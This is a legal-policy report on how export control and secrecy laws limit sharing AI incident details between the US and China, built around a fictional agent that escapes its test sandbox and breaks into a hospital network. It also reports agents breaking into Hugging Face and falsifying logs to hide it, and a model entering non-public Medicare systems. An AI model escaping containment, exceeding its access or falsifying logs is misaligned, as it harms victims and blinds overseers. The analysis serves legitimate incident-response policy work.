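# Export control and classification law as barriers to sharing AI incident details

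## What is in an AI incident report, and which laws can stop it at the border?

An AI incident report describes how an AI system caused harm, or nearly did. It covers what happened, when, by what technical route, and why the safeguards failed. When the harm crosses a border, the company that built the system usually knows most about the cause, while the people who have to limit the damage live under a different government. Two bodies of law restrict what the company and its government may tell them. Export control law governs the sending of sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge abroad, and under the US version an email or a phone call can count as an export. Secrecy law, which Americans call classification law, governs who may see information that a government has marked as secret. Legislators and officials wrote these rules for weapons, spies and strategic industries. How they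 apply to a warning about a runaway AI system is partly unsettled, and the question became practical in September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for such warnings.

### The US–China incident channel

On 20 September 2026, at talks in Manhattan, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. The talks did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Five days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for super intelligence, the US government's name for AI since September 2026. The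 two countries also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Bessent gave a fuller description on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*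 (2026) reports him as saying that either government could swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its SI models. If "its" means the notifying country's own models, the country whose developer is at fault would have to report the incident, and that country's export and secrecy laws also cover the most useful information.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the meeting added little. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the Chinese summary promised greater cooperation on AI without giving details. Journalists who covered the meeting reported no decision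 about the incident channel.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips and on Chinese companies' remote use of them. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote that rule, so Bessent's department negotiates the alerts and also helped write the latest export restrictions. The two policies are formally compatible, but a company lawyer who has to approve a message to China will notice that violating the restrictions carries penalties and that nobody has announced a penalty for staying silent.

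Neither government has said publicly what would trigger an alert, who would staff the channel, or what an alert would contain. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage to people or the economy, and his example is a hospital knocked out by a cyberattack that an AI system launched by accident. Triolo also said that before the governments can agree on a threshold for alerting each other, each needs a domestic system that requires its own AI companies to report serious incidents. Without one, American officials may have nothing to send through the channel.

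The earlier US-China AI dialogue, held in Geneva in May 2024, is a discouraging precedent for staffing. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch that Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises. A diplomat who cannot understand an alert about a software flaw, and has no engineer to pass it to, can do little with it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* records that the dialogue did not continue after the change of US administration.

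The contents of incident reports are discussed least, although they are what the law restricts most. Chan suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Both remarks assume that someone can separate the sensitive part of a report from the useful part, which is not obvious. A notice that contains too little is also risky. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

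News since Shenzhen has not filled these gaps. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reported that on 30 November US agencies warned American firms that they risk penalties in China for complying with US sanctions and export controls. China's Ministry of Commerce called the warning a smear. In principle, a US developer with business in China could be punished at home for sending information and in China for withholding it. On 3 December White House officials met the companies that had signed the administration's AI accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year. That should increase the number of people able to write an incident report,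 but the White House's summary of the meeting did not mention sending reports abroad.

### The incident file

An invented case makes the legal questions concrete. Suppose that a US developer is testing an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out long tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. The agent gets out of its test environment, finds a flaw in a widely used remote-access program, and breaks into a hospital network in China, where several clinical systems stop working. A day later the developer holds eight items. Call them the incident file:

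1. The fact that the incident happened, with its time and place.
2. The network addresses that the agent reached and the traces it left there, such as file names by which a defender can recognise it.
3. The flaw in the remote-access program, which the program's maker has not yet fixed.
4. The exploit code, a working program that the agent wrote to get through the flaw.
5. The agent's logs and transcripts, which record the commands it ran and the text it produced while working out what to do.
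6. The developer's account of how it trained the agent and why the containment failed.
7. The model itself, which another laboratory would need in order to reproduce the behaviour. In practice this means the model weights, the numbers that the model learned in training; whoever has them can run the model.
8. A US intelligence assessment of how far the agent has spread, which officials have shown to the few employees who hold security clearances.

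The hospital's engineers need items 1 to 3 within hours, because they can hardly remove the agent or close the hole without them. They need the logs and the account of the containment failure (items 5 and 6) a little later to judge whether the agent will come back. It is much less clear that they ever need the weights. Item 3 is the most urgent item to send but also one of the riskiest, because a skilled attacker can often write exploit code from a good description of a flaw. It stays risky until every other user of the program has installed a fix.

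The case is fictional, but similar things have happened. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If agents can falsify logs, investigators cannot safely rely on the victim's logs, and the developer's own copy (item 5) becomes much more valuable. OpenAI has also said that one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, and that the company found no evidence of access to individual patients' records.

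In the reverse case, a Chinese developer's agent breaks into a hospital network in the United States. The Chinese developer then holds the same items, with an assessment by Chinese state security in place of the American one, and the American hospital waits for an explanation. Both countries' laws can matter in either case, because victims also hold evidence. When the Chinese hospital in the original case wants to send its server records to the American developer for diagnosis, Chinese law governs that transfer, even though the fault lay in the United States.

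### The legal terms

Under US law, sending goods, software or technical information out of the country is an export. The rules that matter most for the incident file are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They cover civilian goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both ordinary and military uses. Emailing the agent's logs to Beijing is an export, and reading out the technical parts over the phone can be one too. Most exports need no permission, so the engineer who does this is not necessarily breaking the law. Whether incident details are controlled depends on how closely the information relates to developing, producing or using an item on the US control list.

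A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a person with protected status such as a refugee. The term also covers foreign governments and companies organised under foreign law. If the developer shows controlled technical information to an engineer who is a foreign person, even at its office in San Francisco, the EAR treat this as an export to that engineer's country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

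A licence is the government's written permission for an export that would otherwise be illegal. Whether the developer needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS also grants standing permissions, called licence exceptions, which exporters who meet the stated conditions may use without applying. A hospital under attack cannot wait for a decision on an ordinary licence application.

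Classified information is anything a government has formally marked as secret because its release would damage national security. In the United States, only people with a security clearance and a work-related need may see it, and passing it to a foreign official requires a separate decision to release it. In the incident file, these rules clearly apply to the intelligence assessment.

China's counterpart to classified information is the state secret, which is a wider category. It covers economic and social development and science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy, so a serious accident at a Chinese AI company could fall under it without any military connection. China also has an export control law, data laws that restrict sending many kinds of records abroad, and separate rules on newly found software flaws.

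Governments have real reasons for these laws. Export controls exist to keep military and technical capabilities away from rivals, and US officials now apply that reasoning directly to AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, after Shenzhen, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use. Classification protects sources and methods as much as facts. An accurate map of the agent's spread through Chinese networks might save other hospitals, but it would also show Chinese officials which of their networks American intelligence can see into. China's secrecy law protects the state's control over what outsiders learn, and its data laws serve privacy as well as national security. The passage in the incident file that helps a defender may be the same one that one of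 these laws exists to keep from being shared abroad.

### Who sends and who receives

Which laws matter most also depends on who sends the report. For a developer, export control is the main obstacle. Classification law seldom covers what a company finds out by itself, although it does cover whatever officials have shown the company in confidence. Government officials are constrained mainly by secrecy rules, but the government that classified a fact can also decide to release it, and the EAR make special provision for the government's own exports. An independent evaluator, meaning an outside organisation that tests models or investigates failures, may be in the weakest position. It may hold logs under a contract that forbids sharing them, and some of its staff may be foreign persons. Moving the work to London does not necessarily help, because US export rules can still apply to American technical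 information after it has left the country.

Incident details are easier to share with an ally than with a rival. US export rules treat Australia far more leniently than China, and the US and Australia have shared intelligence for decades, so a full technical account of the Medicare incident could go to Canberra on terms that no Chinese ministry would get. The incident channel is meant for rival governments. But a rival company may well be the recipient that matters, since the flawed remote-access program could come from a Chinese software maker, and only its maker can fix it. US rules consider the individual recipient as well as the country, and some Chinese firms are on blacklists that would block a message another firm in the same city could lawfully receive. If the rival is a competing laboratory in California, the message crosses no border, and export law applies only through the laboratory's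 foreign staff.

The channel runs from government to government, so a warning sent through it changes hands at least three times, going from the developer to Washington, then to Beijing, then to the hospital. Export law does not stop the developer from telling US officials. The later steps are harder because US officials may combine the developer's facts with intelligence and classify the result, and Chinese officials then decide, under their own secrecy rules, how much the hospital's engineers can read.

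These are the laws that could apply to each item. Whether they do apply depends on the exact contents, the sender and the recipient.

| Item in the incident file | US law that may apply | Chinese law that may apply in the mirror case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fact, time and place | Classification, if officials learned it from intelligence | State secrecy |
| 2. Addresses and traces | Export control; classification, if they come from intelligence | Data laws; state secrecy |
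| 3. Unpatched flaw | Export control; classification, if an agency was keeping the flaw secret | Rules on software flaws; state secrecy |
| 4. Exploit code | Export control | Export control; rules on software flaws |
| 5. Logs and transcripts | Export control, including deemed exports | Data laws; state secrecy |
| 6. Training and containment failure | Export control, including deemed exports | State secrecy; export control |
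| 7. The model itself | Export control | Export control |
| 8. Intelligence assessment | Classification | State secrecy |

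## When does US export law treat incident details as controlled technology?

Before a US developer sends the incident file to China, its lawyers have to check, in order, whether the EAR cover the information, whether an entry on the US control list describes it, and whether that entry requires a licence for China. Last, they check who will receive it, because some recipients trigger a licence requirement even for material that no entry describes. Most of the file can go to the hospital without a licence, but the same text may need one if it goes to a Chinese software company. Parts of the agent's logs are hard to classify regardless of who receives them.

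### Is the information subject to the EAR?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (EAR Part 734) treats everything in the United States, and everything of US origin wherever it is now, as "subject to the EAR". The phrase means that the Bureau has authority over an item, not that an exporter necessarily needs a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security can control information only if it is "technology". Its *Definitions of Terms* describes technology as information needed to develop, make, use, install, maintain or repair an item. An item can be a physical object, software or other technology. The information can be in any form, so even what someone sees at a glance on a screen can count.

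The sentence "our AI agent entered your network at 02:14 on Tuesday and your clinical systems stopped soon afterwards" is not technology, because nobody can use it to build, run or repair anything. The EAR do not cover it, so the developer can send it to anyone in China, including a company on a US blacklist. A description of the flaw in the remote-access program is probably technology, because the program is an item and its maker needs the description to repair it. If so, BIS has authority over the description even if no licence is needed.

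Part 734 also excludes some kinds of technical information from the EAR, such as published material and "non-proprietary system descriptions". A general outline of how the agent works may qualify as a system description if it contains no trade secrets.

If an evaluator in London writes a report that includes US technology that would need a licence for China, it can usually send the report there outside the EAR only if that technology makes up 25 per cent or less of the report's value. The limit is 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries, and there is no such allowance for US encryption technology. The evaluator also has to file a one-time report with BIS before it relies on the rule. A percentage of value makes sense for a machine with American parts, but incident reports are hard to value because nobody sells them.

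### Is it on the control list?

The Commerce Control List sorts items into ten categories and five groups, and each entry's code, its ECCN, identifies its category and group. In 4E001, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, while the D in 4D004 stands for software. Anything subject to the EAR that no entry describes is classified as EAR99, and exporters can send it to most places, including China, without a licence. BIS can also place an unlisted item under a temporary code while it decides on a permanent classification, so last year's legal advice may be out of date.

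The list generally controls technology only if it is "required" for a listed item, meaning it is "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance. BIS gives the example of an imaginary product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or more. A manufacturer using production techniques A, B and C can reach only 399 MHz, but adding D and E brings the product to 400 MHz. Only D and E are "required" technology, although the manufacturer needs all five to reach that speed.

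This test keeps much incident reporting off the control list. If the developer mentions that it trained the agent on chips that need a licence for China, the reader learns which chips they were and what went wrong in the training run, but nothing that helps make such a chip. BIS also defines "use" narrowly, as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing, so advice on operating a machine is not "use" technology by itself. Such advice needs a licence only if the control list entry names operation separately.

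Three groups of entries are the likeliest to matter in an AI incident.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protective countermeasures. It must also either extract or change data, or divert a program so that it runs instructions from outside. According to BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), the control list does not include finished intrusion software. ECCN 4D004 covers software that generates, delivers or commands it, 4A005 covers equipment with the same functions, and 4E001 covers technology for developing, producing or using that software or equipment. Paragraph 4E001.c also covers technology for developing intrusion software itself.

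In the incident file, the exploit code, which an attacker could run at once, is therefore EAR99, while an explanation of how to write such code may be listed technology. BIS explicitly accepts that the code is EAR99, and a researcher who privately sends an exploit to a software maker outside the United States needs no authorisation from it. Controls on the explanation would be a serious obstacle without an exemption. Akin Gump's *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2022), a law firm's table of the entries, records that a note to 4E001 exempts technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

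The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed on the entries in 2013. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) justified them by pointing to the use of such tools for surveillance, espionage and disrupting networks. Cybersecurity companies objected that the wording was too broad. According to the Bureau's October 2021 rule, the United States renegotiated the entries with the group in 2016 and 2017, and the changes of December 2017 included the exemption for disclosure and incident response. Without that renegotiation, the engineer would face a much harder legal question in explaining to the hospital how the agent got in.

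However, the exemption depends on who receives the information. BIS applies it when the recipient is responsible for fixing the problem, and the information must be for that purpose. The hospital's network administrators qualify, but a Chinese AI laboratory that wants to learn from the accident to keep its own agents from escaping the same way probably does not.

That limit affects the account of the containment failure. One of BIS's examples of a protective countermeasure is sandboxing, which means running a program in a closed environment where it can do no damage. The agent in the incident file got out of its test environment before it attacked anyone. If it did so by writing code that defeated a sandbox and then ran its own instructions, the code may be intrusion software. A detailed explanation of how to write that code, which is what safety researchers abroad would want most, may then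 fall under 4E001.c.

ECCN 3A090 covers AI chips above set performance thresholds, and 3E001 covers technology for developing or producing many kinds of listed electronics. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the chip rules, describes their aim as restricting exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. An ordinary account of an accident contains no controlled chip technology. But if a chip company uses an AI agent to work on its designs and the agent misbehaves, the logs may reproduce those designs.

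**Biological agents.** ECCN 1C351 lists dangerous human and animal pathogens and toxins, and 1E001 covers technology for developing or producing them. Suppose a chatbot gives a user in another country workable instructions for growing a listed pathogen, and its developer wants to warn that country's health ministry. The developer can name the pathogen, the user and the date, since none of these helps anyone grow it. It can probably also share laboratory steps that work for harmless organisms too, because 1E001 controls only "required" technology and these steps probably don't qualify. But the ministry will want to know whether the instructions would have worked, and the developer may be unable to show that without sending the steps specific to the listed pathogen, which need a licence.

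In all three cases, a plain account of what happened stays off the list because it describes an event, while the entries cover know-how. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied this distinction to cyber incidents in its FAQs. It said the cybersecurity controls do not cover describing attackers' tactics, identifying products that seem to contain a flaw, or warning network owners that someone may have broken in. An AI developer can rely on that answer for much of its first warning. BIS wrote it about human attackers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on who the attacker is.

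### Does the entry require a licence for China?

Each entry lists reasons for control, such as national security or biological weapons. The exporter looks up those reasons in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Country Chart*, a table of countries and reasons where an X means the exporter needs a licence.

Exporters need a licence to send items covered by the intrusion-software entries to any destination except Canada, unless a licence exception applies, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. Australia and China therefore have the same basic licence requirement, but the exceptions are far more generous to Australia.

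If the hospital were in Iran or Cuba, even most EAR99 material would need a license, and Treasury sanctions might also apply. The fact that the attack happened would still not count as technology.

### Who is receiving it?

The rules discussed so far depend on what the information is and where it is going. Part 744 of the EAR adds rules that depend on who receives it and what they will do with it.

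The Entity List names organisations that the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. For many of them, exporters need a licence for every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, and BIS refuses applications by default. The Commerce Department has added several Chinese AI developers to the list: SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek in 2019; Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, in January 2025; and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025.

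A technical detail can need a licence even if no control-list entry describes it. Suppose the maker of the flawed remote-access program is a Chinese company on the Entity List. The incident-response exemption takes the description of the flaw out of 4E001, but the Bureau of Industry and Security says that the information then becomes EAR99, which is still subject to the EAR, and that other triggers, such as the Entity List, may still apply. The developer would therefore need a licence to tell the maker how its own product is broken. Without one, the developer could still say that the product has a serious flaw and that customers should disconnect it, since that is hardly technology. The maker would then have to find the flaw itself while attackers looked for it too.

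Sending the description to the hospital and letting the hospital forward it may not solve this, because a transfer inside China can also need a licence if the item is subject to the EAR. The developer cannot protect itself by not asking what the hospital will do. BIS defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists or will occur, and it infers that awareness from conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts.

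Ownership complicates the check further. The August 2026 text of Part 734 extends the Entity List rules on certain foreign-made goods to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed organisations, and refers to a similar provision for the list as a whole. The Commerce Department introduced the ownership rule in September 2025 and suspended it for a year that November under a trade truce with Beijing, so a developer has to confirm whether it applies on the day it sends anything. While the rule applies, the developer has to find out who owns the software maker as well as search the list for its name, and ownership may be hard to establish quickly from Chinese corporate records.

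Separate rules apply to military recipients. For China, the military end-user rule has covered only a set list of items, and most of the incident file would fall outside that list. The rule on military-intelligence users covers everything subject to the EAR. The Chinese armed forces run large hospitals, so the developer should at least find out who runs the hospital it is writing to.

Limits on support by US persons go further, because they can apply when no controlled item changes hands. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that the EAR do not generally control services, so an American engineer may help a foreign hospital restore its systems as long as the work exports no controlled software or technology. BIS also says that running a security-testing program on a foreign client's network from a server in the United States is not an export of the program. But Part 734 makes an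 exception for certain activities of US persons connected with weapons of mass destruction, missiles and military intelligence. A US person can be a citizen, a permanent resident, a company organised under US law or anyone in the United States. If the agent had broken into a Chinese military-intelligence network instead of a hospital, an American who helped to clean it might need a licence even without exporting anything controlled.

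### Can the agent's own words be controlled technology?

The agent's logs are the hardest part of the incident file to assess, because nobody chose what the agent wrote as it worked. The logs might include a method for defeating a type of sandbox. If the agent had been reading engineering files, the logs might include technical data unrelated to the accident.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law already covers AI model outputs. The EAR and the separate US rules on arms exports both define technology by its content. A schematic for a missile guidance system is controlled whether an engineer drew it or a model wrote it, because the damage comes from the information. According to the article, the exclusion for published information does not remove the problem, because a model can combine scattered public facts into guidance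 that nobody has published, and an answer to one user is not a publication.

The article supports this with tests by the Law Reform Institute. Working with an expert in arms export classification, the institute asked publicly available models from four leading US developers ordinary questions, without trying to bypass their safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled arms data in at least one category of weapon. The institute did not publish the categories. It acknowledges that the tests did not measure how often models produce such information, and that nobody built anything from the answers to check whether they were right.

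The second limit also matters legally, because technology is information *necessary* for making or using an item, and a confident but wrong design is not obviously necessary for either. According to the article, neither agency has issued authoritative guidance on the question, so nobody knows how BIS would treat a transcript that mixes correct and invented engineering. I think the article's central claim, that AI output can be controlled technology, is very likely right on the wording of the definitions. How much of a typical transcript it covers is much less certain.

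Most of the article deals with a different situation, in which a foreign user asks a chatbot for controlled information. The exporter is hard to identify there, and the article concludes that it is most defensibly the company that built and deployed the model. If the developer emails the incident logs to China, the developer is plainly the exporter. The question is harder for whatever the agent left behind. If the agent wrote controlled technology to a disk in the hospital, then on the article's reasoning the developer may have exported it without a licence before anyone noticed the accident, in which case its own honest incident report would be evidence against it. BIS treats voluntary disclosure as a reason for leniency, but a company deciding how much to tell a foreign government will see the risk.

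Checking the logs also takes time. The article estimates that an expert needs hours to decide whether a piece of technical information is controlled, and an agent that ran for several days can produce thousands of pages of logs. The developer can search them for commands that touched the hospital's machines, send those first, and hold back the agent's reasoning until someone has read it. This is probably sensible, but it delays the evidence that would show the hospital whether the agent meant to return.

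### When do the arms regulations take over?

The State Department regulates military items separately, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). If an item is on the US Munitions List, the ITAR apply to it and the EAR do not. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that exploits for military offensive cyber operations may be on that list. If the developer had trained the agent for the armed forces, the exploit code in the incident file would therefore need to be checked against the list. Finding it there would greatly change the result, because the State Department has a policy of refusing arms exports to China. The EAR also do not apply to some nuclear technology, which other agencies control exclusively.

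### The incident file, items 1 to 6

The table assumes a civilian developer and a civilian hospital that is not on any blacklist. The last column shows how the answers change if the recipient is a Chinese company that, under the Entity List, can't be sent anything subject to the EAR without a licence.

| Item | Likely status under the EAR | To the hospital | To a company on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
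| 1. Fact, time and place | Not technology | No licence | No licence |
| 2. Addresses and traces | Mostly not technology | No licence | Probably no licence, unless the traces include code |
| 3. Unpatched flaw | EAR99 technology when sent for repair | No licence | Licence |
| 4. Exploit code | EAR99 software | No licence | Licence |
| 5. Logs and transcripts | Mixed: plain facts, EAR99 and possibly listed technology | No licence for most of it; a licence for any listed technology that the incident-response exemption does not cover | Licence for any technology in them |
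| 6. Training and containment failure | Mostly EAR99; possibly 4E001 for a sandbox escape | Usually no licence | Licence for the technical parts |

The hospital can thus lawfully get almost everything it needs in the first hours. Item 6 has the least certain answer in the table. An account of how the developer trained a general-purpose agent does not contain the model weights, and it is hard to fit into any of the entries described above. But if the developer had built the system specifically to generate or deliver intrusion software, the system might fall under 4D004, and the account of its development under 4E001. Two companies' nearly identical reports on nearly identical escapes could therefore be classified differently because one company was building a hacking tool.

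### What does a mistake cost, and how long does permission take?

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison for an individual and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. In civil cases, BIS can impose a fine of up to $300,000 per violation (adjusted for inflation to $374,474 by 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. An incident report has no price, so the fixed sum will normally be the maximum per violation, but a developer that sends twenty messages may have committed twenty violations. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, which would hurt an AI developer with customers around the world far more than the fine.

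Civil liability is strict, meaning the government does not have to prove that the company knew it was breaking the rules. Just Security points out that a developer would not automatically escape liability even if a user had tricked its model into producing controlled information. Some rules on end users do require knowledge, but the ban on sending a listed item to China without a licence does not. Intending to help a hospital would be a reason for leniency at most.

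Getting a license is slow for an emergency. BIS has 90 days to decide an ordinary application or refer it to the president, and its reported averages in the early 2020s ran from about a month to six weeks. A developer that only needs to know how its information is classified can ask BIS, which under the regulations should answer a classification request within 14 days and a request for an advisory opinion within 30. Asking is optional because exporters normally classify their own items, so in the first hours the company's lawyers will have to decide. They can quickly approve items 1 to 4 for the hospital while someone else reads the logs.

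## Can a company's foreign staff and foreign testers see the incident file?

Before anyone writes to the Chinese hospital, the developer's own engineers have to read the incident file, and some of them will be foreign nationals. According to Just Security, foreign nationals make up a substantial part of the US AI workforce in key technical fields. They can open most of the file, because the deemed-export rule restricts only material that would need a licence if the company sent it to the person's own country. The agent's logs are harder to share because nobody has classified them for export control in the first hours.

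### What counts as a release?

The deemed-export rule covers source code as well as technology, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled version that a machine runs, so a foreign engineer may be allowed to run a program even if she is not allowed to read its source code.

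Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects something and the inspection reveals technology, or when someone passes technology on in speech or writing. During an incident, this can happen when engineers share a screen on a video call or paste log extracts into a chat channel.

On this wording, a foreign engineer who has permission to open a folder but never opens it has received nothing. But anyone who causes a release by using "access information", such as a password or decryption key, needs the same authorisation as for an export. A company that gave its whole response team the password would also struggle to show later who had read which files.

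Some releases may have happened before the incident. If the engineer supervising the test was a foreign person, she may have read a controlled passage on her screen as the agent wrote it.

### Who is exempt, and which country counts for everyone else?

The deemed export rule exempts US citizens, green card holders, refugees and people with asylum, but a work visa gives no exemption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, list students, scholars, technical experts and diplomats among the people the rule covers.

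For everyone the rule covers, BIS goes by the country where the person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. BIS gives the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain. Releasing technology to him is an export to Britain, even when he visits Germany or comes to work in the United States. If he becomes a British citizen and keeps his Indian passport, he still counts as British. If someone's status is unclear, the exporter can ask BIS, which looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties.

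The State Department's arms regulations, the ITAR, are stricter than the EAR. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a release to a foreign person under the ITAR is an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. A tester who was born a Chinese citizen and became British last year is therefore treated as British under the EAR but as both British and Chinese under the ITAR, and the State Department would normally refuse a licence to share the file with them.

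Under the EAR, a Chinese engineer on a work visa can therefore read EAR99 material, the unlisted kind, as freely as the hospital can.

The answer can also depend on the person's employer. BIS gives the example of an Indian executive who joins an American company's training programme while on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List. Because he still works for that organisation, telling him anything subject to the EAR counts as telling his employer, so the company needs a licence even for technology it could otherwise send to India freely. The organisation's restrictions do not apply to someone who has left it. By the same reasoning, a company would need a licence to show the description of the unpatched flaw to a visiting researcher on leave from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but probably not to a former employee of the academy.

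### What can they open in the first hours?

Suppose the developer's response team includes a British citizen and a Chinese citizen, both on work visas and neither employed by a listed organisation.

| Item in the incident file | British engineer | Chinese engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fact, time and place | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Addresses and traces | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Unpatched flaw | Yes, for the repair | Yes, for the repair |
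| 4. Exploit code | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Logs and transcripts | Yes, except that some listed technology needs a licence | Yes, except that most listed technology needs a licence |
| 6. Training and containment failure | Yes, for the repair; for other purposes, details of a sandbox escape may need a licence or a licence exception | Same |
| 7. The model itself | Yes, unless the Commerce Department has required a licence by letter | Same |
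| 8. Intelligence assessment | No, without a security clearance | No, without a security clearance |

The incident-response exemption depends on the recipient's job. If a Chinese engineer built the sandbox and has to fix it, the exemption probably covers telling them how the agent got out. It is less likely to cover telling a colleague who wants the same explanation for a research project.

In 2026, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which had extended export controls to model weights, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But in June of that year, a letter from BIS had led Anthropic to cut off its foreign employees' access to two of its models for more than two weeks, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

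The incident-response exemption does not help if the logs contain chip designs the agent read or steps it wrote out for growing a pathogen. A foreign engineer searching the transcript for the escape may come across this material by accident. A cautious company would let only exempt staff read the raw logs first and have them pass on the parts that plainly contain no listed technology. To do this, the company must already know everyone's immigration status, since it may not want to start asking during an incident. BIS says that the information it requests usually comes from CVs and background checks.

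The company cannot get a licence in time. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), each application covers one person, and BIS returns any that list more. The company has to supply the person's passport, visa, work authorisation and CV, and explain any gaps in the CV. It also has to describe how it will keep the technology from everyone else and give the control-list number of the technology it wants to release. A team with six foreign engineers would need six applications, each identifying technology in logs that nobody has finished reading.

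BIS's policy is to approve these applications if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the licence conditions, so most ordinary engineers would presumably get their licences, but weeks too late. A company could apply in advance for the people it expects to need, but the application has to define the technical scope of what they will see, and the contents of an agent's logs are hard to predict.

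### What is the evidence that the rule delays safety work?

The fullest argument that export law restricts this access comes from biosecurity testing, in which specialists test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, published by Lawfare, that such tests can break export law even when American companies run them entirely inside the United States.

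Export controls affect foreign specialists who work for AI developers or for their testers. Developers hire outside evaluators such as Deloitte Consulting and Nemesys Insights, and work with government partners including Britain's AI institute. Many leading biosecurity experts come from Canada, Britain and the European Union. Bloomfield and colleagues give the examples of a Canadian at an AI company who writes prompts to draw out a method for making ricin, a poison, and an American evaluator whose test protocol shows a British employee of the developer how to weaponise anthrax spores. They consider the first case potentially subject to the EAR and the second to the ITAR. Sharing the test report with an academic from the EU who analyses it at an American university could fall under either.

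The information at risk includes techniques for modifying pathogens, ways to synthesise toxins and methods for turning either into weapons. It can appear in the evaluators' prompts, the model's answers and the report of the results. Repairing the model's safeguards may mean sharing this information again. Bloomfield and colleagues say confidential test results generally would not qualify for the exclusions for published information and fundamental research.

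Authorisation can take "a month or more", they write, while competition pushes companies to finish their tests within weeks. A company can then delay its model's release, accept a worse test by using only American testers, or break the law. One test cycle may need several authorisations from two agencies with different criteria.

The legal analysis is detailed, but there is little evidence of actual delay. Bloomfield and colleagues give no licensing data to support their figure and name no company that postponed a test or left out an expert. Their estimate does fit the averages BIS has reported for ordinary licences. Khawam and Schnabel also work at the Law Reform Institute, which ran the tests of model outputs described earlier, so the two articles are not independent.

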